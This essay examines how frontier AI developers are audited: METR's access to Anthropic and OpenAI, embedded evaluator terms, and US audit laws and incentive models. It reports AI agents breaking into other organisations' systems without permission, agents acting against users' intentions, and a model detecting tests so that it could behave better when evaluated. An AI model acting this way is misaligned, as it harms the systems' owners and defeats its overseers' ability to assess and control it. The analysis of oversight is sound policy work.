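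The doubling is uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence. Still, this was the first independent estimate available to outsiders that drew on the company's internal data.

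METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the study, comes closer to a finding about compliance. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A company that doesn't notice it has crossed a threshold may also miss the duties that come with it. Anthropic's August report lists an update to the early-warning threshold among the changes since the previous report, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on which date.

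This time, Anthropic redacted a great deal. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. It said that some of the most important findings behind those conclusions depended on such information, and acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

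The October review drew on little evidence and Anthropic redacted nothing from it, while the November study drew on far more evidence, much of which readers couldn't see. Deeper access raises *a*, the chance that the auditor sees a problem, but it can also mean that outsiders have to take the audit on trust.

But deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 drew on internal models and non-public information from all four. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR said they had no editorial control and, except where its report noted otherwise, had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The November study may have needed more redactions because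 its subject, how to make AI research faster, was a trade secret.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026, the company invited outsiders to investigate why the models had behaved as they did. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the investigation. CNBC (2026) reports that METR did not accept payment from OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers first had two days on site and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. For three people, that is at most 18 person-days of work on site.

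The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the researchers lacked good approaches for overseeing the actions and goals of AI agents when many of them work together. His admission gives outsiders a reason to question any developer that claims to oversee such groups well.

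OpenAI called the investigation independent and published its own technical report on the same day. The researchers took no fee and wrote their own report, so it is fair to call their conclusions independent. But OpenAI decided when they could visit and for how long, which limited what they could find. Finding no problems in six days would be weak evidence against problems that take weeks to uncover.

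Another case suggests that an outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems without permission. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other incident as serious.

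METR therefore raised the company's own *a* just by asking for the records. But the wider search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because a Claude model checked the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers who can't read everything depend on staff to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees and said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained core to its safety work.

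Both accounts could be partly true. Information that is useful to an evaluator may well be sensitive, so one side could see an employee's sharing it as cooperation and the other as a breach of policy. Each side also has an interest in its own account being believed. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what information was involved, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators.

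The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If three employees know about a skipped safety test and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has a 66 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 10 per cent, the evaluator's chance falls to 27 per cent, even though its formal access to documents and systems hasn't changed.

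### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would work inside the company, as bank examiners work inside banks, and could check during a model's training whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

The two companies were less willing to give up control over what the evaluators published. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed that it can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what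 they cover. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, which predated the agreement.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The terms vary widely between evaluators at both companies:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
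| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture), at Anthropic | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Anthropic pays; terms still at an early stage |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold information |
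| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers need OpenAI's prior approval |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. The evaluators can't share their work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will try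 to share it if a question requires it.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Apollo Research will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will produce two reports, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about management, especially so soon after the dismissals.

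Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have access to some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is much more access than outside testers used to get.

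Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors, but said it did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. This criticism seems right, because the assessors could speak only to approved staff and couldn't read internal messages. An employee with those restrictions would struggle to do most jobs at the company.

The word "embedded" also covers different kinds of work. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models and will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That is closer to consulting than auditing. If OpenAI controls the work, it would be first-party under the standards bodies' definitions, even though Goodfire is a separate company.

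Accenture also has financial ties to Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Anthropic could therefore punish an unwelcome report by taking that other work away, as Enron could have done with the consulting it bought from Arthur Andersen.

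On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture may not meet the first condition, depending on what counts as significant. Anthropic said that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments, and that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent.

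As of early December 2026, the embedded programmes are only weeks old. METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic were done under earlier agreements, so they don't show whether embedding works. A finding that embarrasses the host would be a good early test, because outsiders could see whether the evaluator published it promptly and kept its access afterwards.

### Government testers

Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income, so they have less to lose by reporting a problem. The best-known institute, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that OpenAI's Astra model could attack software supply chains in simulated environments, according to Forkast. It also published a report on an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model did things the testers hadn't authorised. Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts when it wrote about its own four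 incidents in September.

The second report is partly an admission by the institute, since the incident happened during its own test. Both reports describe what models can do or did under test conditions, but they don't show whether the developers kept their safety promises.

In an early post on outside testing, UK AISI said the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Models have since become harder to test in at least one way. According to Forkast, when Astra was set to reason at length, Apollo Research found signs in 41.1 per cent of samples that the model had detected the test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so even a government tester with no conflict of interest could pass a model that should fail.

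### Tests that need nobody's permission

Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 that were done without the developers' involvement, all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Every evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model on the list was done in partnership with the developer.

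A tester with only public access can choose its own tests and doesn't need to show the developer a draft, but it can't examine the model as deeply. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers treated publication. Evaluators could publish without approval if they had independently tested the released model, but they needed OpenAI's permission if they had tested it before release, when few others had access.

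Early access can be very short too. SecureBio agreed to five business days of access to Astra before its release and got four, although it had already reduced the scope of its work. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

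### How large and independent are the evaluators?

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than five times its total contributions in 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic make up more than 12 per cent of its staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. The leading developers have thousands of employees and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

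Some tests are also expensive to run properly. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about real ones, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the evaluators' pay.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies do give METR free use of their models, and they can refuse it access to new ones. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

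Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for accountants applied, that it is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has.

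METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, though outsiders can't know what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written. The objection about METR's size is harder to answer, because it used AI agents to review the material at OpenAI when it had too few people and too little time, and it now has teams working at two companies. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, but it would have to explain why publicly.

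Developers can also reasonably worry about the security of small evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident. But an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and one with fewer than 50 employees has to defend itself against some of the same attackers as companies many times its size.

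## Who should choose, pay and oversee the auditors of frontier AI developers?

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. In 2026, American lawmakers began to require outside audits, so that developers could not end them when they became awkward. But under most of the new laws and bills, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. How much harm this does depends partly on who can punish a careless auditor and who reads the full report.

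### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set safety outcomes, license private regulators, and require developers to buy oversight from one of them. It might require, for example, that no released model give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and let the private regulators work out how to test for this. A regulator whose clients repeatedly failed to meet the required outcomes could lose its licence.

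According to the Institute for Law and AI, the argument for private regulators is that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their tests.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a related model built around licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers that choose to take part get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl points out that Fathom's version leaves out Hadfield and Clark's proposal to let private regulators impose smaller penalties. Without this power, an IVO that finds a moderate problem may have to overlook it or refuse the certificate and risk losing the client.

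### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and provides for two kinds of audit.

One is a yearly check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. It would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The developer would hire the auditor, who wouldn't need a licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor could see any records and interview any staff it reasonably needed to, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict note-taking.

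Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months and have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

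These thresholds miss some companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion would need the yearly audit but not an IVO. If it had earned less than $50 million, it would need neither.

The reporting rules are stronger than the terms METR has worked under. An IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't veto it, though it might still discuss a draft with the IVO. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain the redactions, and Commerce could read the original to check whether the developer had removed too much. No official had that role for METR's November study of Anthropic.

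Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. That gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing. But an IVO would have little to fear from anyone except Commerce, because the bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it.

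Under the bill, nobody licenses the yearly auditors, though developers have a strong reason to want them to be lenient. The bill obliges developers to follow their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a 100-day lapse could cost $100 million. An auditor that reported such a lapse could expose its client to that fine.

An IVO's criticism carries less direct risk for the developer. The bill sets no fine for ignoring an IVO's recommendations, although later regulations might make some of them compulsory. The bill's emergency power to restrict a model applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

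LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### What the states have enacted

Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits start in January 2028. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level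 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The developer publishes a redacted summary of the audit. The full report goes to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditor checks whether the company met its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, so a company with weak standards could pass easily.

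Accounts of New York's law differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the New York law required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for it to apply. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

California regulates the auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's IVO bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as passed, so the Institute for Law and AI's statement that it had failed is out of date. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect in January. The laws as signed seem to offer less than the bill the Institute described, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.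 Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports only that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state. Mondaq reports that auditors can't review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. The registration rule was due to start in 2029, but nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

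In one narrower area, California will require operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

A pilot programme in Connecticut lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certificates from these IVOs will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. Having five IVOs could encourage companies to shop for a favourable verdict, as with credit ratings, unless they had to disclose failed attempts. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs.

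Congress could undo some of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, including those in the Illinois law. California's registration rule might survive because it applies to auditors rather than developers.

The EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord of September 2026 leave more to the companies' discretion, because the Code does not define "appropriate" access and the accord has no penalties.

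### Would verifiers compete on quality or on leniency?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks competition is the main attraction of IVOs. In Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so legislators can't write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He wants the government to set one public standard, let licensed verifiers compete to find the best ways of testing against it, and remove those whose work doesn't hold up. He has also argued that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics.

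Scholl thinks both hopes are misplaced. Solid evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics, and Scholl sees no reason why AI tests would fare better. Scholl also expects verifiers to do the least the government will accept and then compete on speed and cost, because developers choose which one to hire. A verifier that spends an extra $2 million on better tests has to charge more for an audit that its client is more likely to fail.

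Freedman and Scholl disagree largely about whom verifiers have to please. Freedman describes verifiers competing for the government's approval, while Scholl describes them competing for developers' business and treating the government's standard as a minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to do both. Licensing would keep out verifiers below some level of quality, but a verifier well above that level would gain from being stricter only if developers wanted a more convincing certificate. Some developers might, since a careful company benefits when outsiders can tell it from a careless one.

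Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, since a verifier would get the same amount of work however good it was.

A weighted draw could avoid this problem. Suppose a regulator rechecks the work of four verifiers and gives them a 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent chance of being assigned to each developer, from most to least accurate. They would still compete on accuracy, and the developer would have no say. But with only six developers, each assigned a verifier once a year, the least accurate verifier would have a 53 per cent chance of getting no work in a given year. The regulator might have to pay verifiers to stay available. It would also have to do some testing of its own to know which verifiers were accurate.

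### Why paying auditors to catch offenders can backfire

If the government pays auditors, the obvious approach of rewarding them for each breach they catch might fail. Bova et al. (2024) used a game-theory model to show why in *Both eyes open*.

In the model, each auditor decides whether to do good or poor audits. A good audit costs more but catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one never does. Companies race to bring new AI to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. They can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to skip it. Over time, auditors and companies copy their highest-earning peers.

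The table shows an auditor's profit under two schemes, using the paper's numbers. A good audit costs an extra 1. A bounty pays 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Steady pay gives every auditor 1.2, but the government takes it back from any auditor that misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

| How companies behave | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, steady pay | Poor auditor, steady pay |
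|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safely only if their auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a poor auditor always earns more than a good one. Raising the bounty to 2 would make good audits profitable if companies were always unsafe, but companies would start to behave safely whenever they had a good auditor. With nobody to catch, the auditor would earn no bounties and cut back its work, and companies could then take risks again without expecting to be caught.

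Steady pay works better because it rewards deterrence. When companies act safely only under a good auditor, only the good auditor keeps its pay. Bova et al. found that under steady pay, many auditors invest in good audits and more companies act safely. Some auditors still become complacent. If companies have long been safe whatever their auditors do, a bad auditor can collect 1.2 for doing almost nothing, as the top row shows. Audit standards then slip until companies notice and start taking risks again.

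Steady pay also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. The model assumes that it does. Suppose instead that it discovers only some of these failures. A good auditor then earns more than a poor one only if

pay at risk × chance of discovery > extra cost of a good audit.

If an auditor's annual pay is 1.2 times the extra cost of a good audit, the government has to discover more than 83 per cent of failures to make good audits more profitable than poor ones. If it discovers only 10 per cent, the pay at risk has to be more than ten times the extra cost. Putting the auditor's licence at risk as well lowers the discovery rate needed. If losing the licence costs the auditor five years of pay at that rate, a 17 per cent chance of discovery is enough.

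The FRONTIER Act's rule for revoking licences therefore resembles the better of the two schemes, because an IVO keeps its income unless it misses something. Gujarat's accuracy bonus had a similar advantage over a bounty, since an auditor could earn it at a clean plant as well as a dirty one.

An informal bounty could have the same effect as an official one. If donors judged METR by how many scandals it uncovered, it would have little reason to keep a team at a company that behaved well. Bova et al. also warn that auditors paid by bounty might exaggerate what they find.

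The model is a guide to incentives and can't predict how real AI auditors would behave. It has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The benefit of steady pay weakens when there are only ten companies, still more than there are at the frontier. Auditors in the model don't take bribes or depend on companies for fees, and adding either would probably make good audits harder to sustain.

### Who checks the auditors?

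In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects auditors' work, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board. Those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so a conflict of interest remains, which the board's oversight is meant to control.

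Commerce would play a similar role under the FRONTIER Act. It could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, like the backchecks in Gujarat. IVOs and developers would have to keep the evidence behind each report for at least five years, which would make old audits easier to recheck. But the bill doesn't require any particular number of extra assessments, and the only fees it charges developers would fund a register of companies. Commerce might skip the rechecks, as Gujarat's regulator was still doing in 2019.

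An overseer also needs standards to judge auditors against. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

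Both have a point, because they seem to be thinking of different tasks. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran a test on the date it promised. Judging whether a safeguard against biological weapons is strong enough is much harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation relied on methods that don't yet exist. The Illinois audits mostly involve the easier task, while IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would take on the harder one.

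David Manheim and colleagues have proposed a standing board to write and update standards for AI audits. A board could make audits easier to compare, but it might also standardise methods too early, which is Freedman's objection to detailed laws. The board could reduce that risk by specifying what auditors must examine and disclose while letting them choose their technical tests. An overseer could then penalise an auditor who didn't open the test logs, and wouldn't have to decide which test of biological knowledge was best.

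### Should the government do the audits itself?

A government auditor doesn't need to win a developer's business. In September 2025, members of Congress proposed a bill to create a Department of Energy programme that would offer standardised and classified testing of AI systems. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as not enacted. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and thinks third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

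*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes, in fields such as aviation, finance, nuclear security and medical software, to see when governments do their own auditing. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were poorly understood and failures could badly hurt outsiders. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms.

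Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

Advanced AI looks more like aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They think private firms under public supervision may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at running tests that only query a model. Private firms would therefore do much of the work of checking whether a developer followed its safety framework, while the government would help assess how dangerous the models are.

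This division seems sensible, but the nine cases can't show that it works. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in each case but didn't measure how well they do it. They assumed that a regime is likely to be effective if its auditors suit the industry's conditions. One of the nine cases is about monitoring risk in financial securities, where the rating agencies' record before 2008 shows that a long-established system can fail badly.

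Staffing is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. It would compete for them with the companies it audits. A government may also have its own interest in an audit's outcome, for instance if it relies on the developer's models or wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

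Bova et al. used their model to compare private auditors with a government that always inspects thoroughly. The government was better at stopping unsafe conduct where the danger justified the delay, but it also slowed companies down where the risk was low. Private auditors largely stopped investing in good audits when the risk was low because they couldn't change how companies behaved. But private auditors in the model still need a government that can spot their mistakes, so Bova et al. see public monitoring and private audits as complements.

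### Separating the fee from the choice

The main designs give the developer different amounts of power:

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can punish the auditor | Who can see the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No dedicated body | Developer and Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Commerce | Developer, Commerce and the US Attorney General |
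| American financial audits | The company | The company | Oversight board | The company; the board can inspect the auditor's working papers |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Regulator, at random | Plant, at a fixed fee | Regulator | Plant and regulator |
| Government auditor | Government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Government | Government |

Letting developers choose their auditors is a bigger problem than letting them pay. In Gujarat, plants still pay for audits, but an auditor can't win more work by pleasing them. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in California and the FRONTIER Act mostly cover other ties, such as investments and past jobs, so a dissatisfied developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

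A compulsory levy would weaken that threat. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. The fees would have to be compulsory, because a company could stop paying into a voluntary fund after an unwelcome report. The cost would be small for the largest developers, since a $5 million audit would be about 0.15 per cent of the yearly AI spending of a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold.

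A public body should also assign the auditors, because collecting the money centrally isn't enough if developers can still choose who receives it. Developers may have reasonable objections to a particular auditor, such as one that also advises a competitor. But if there were only four auditors and each developer could reject one without giving a reason, any of them could always exclude the strictest. The public body would have to decide whether each objection was justified.
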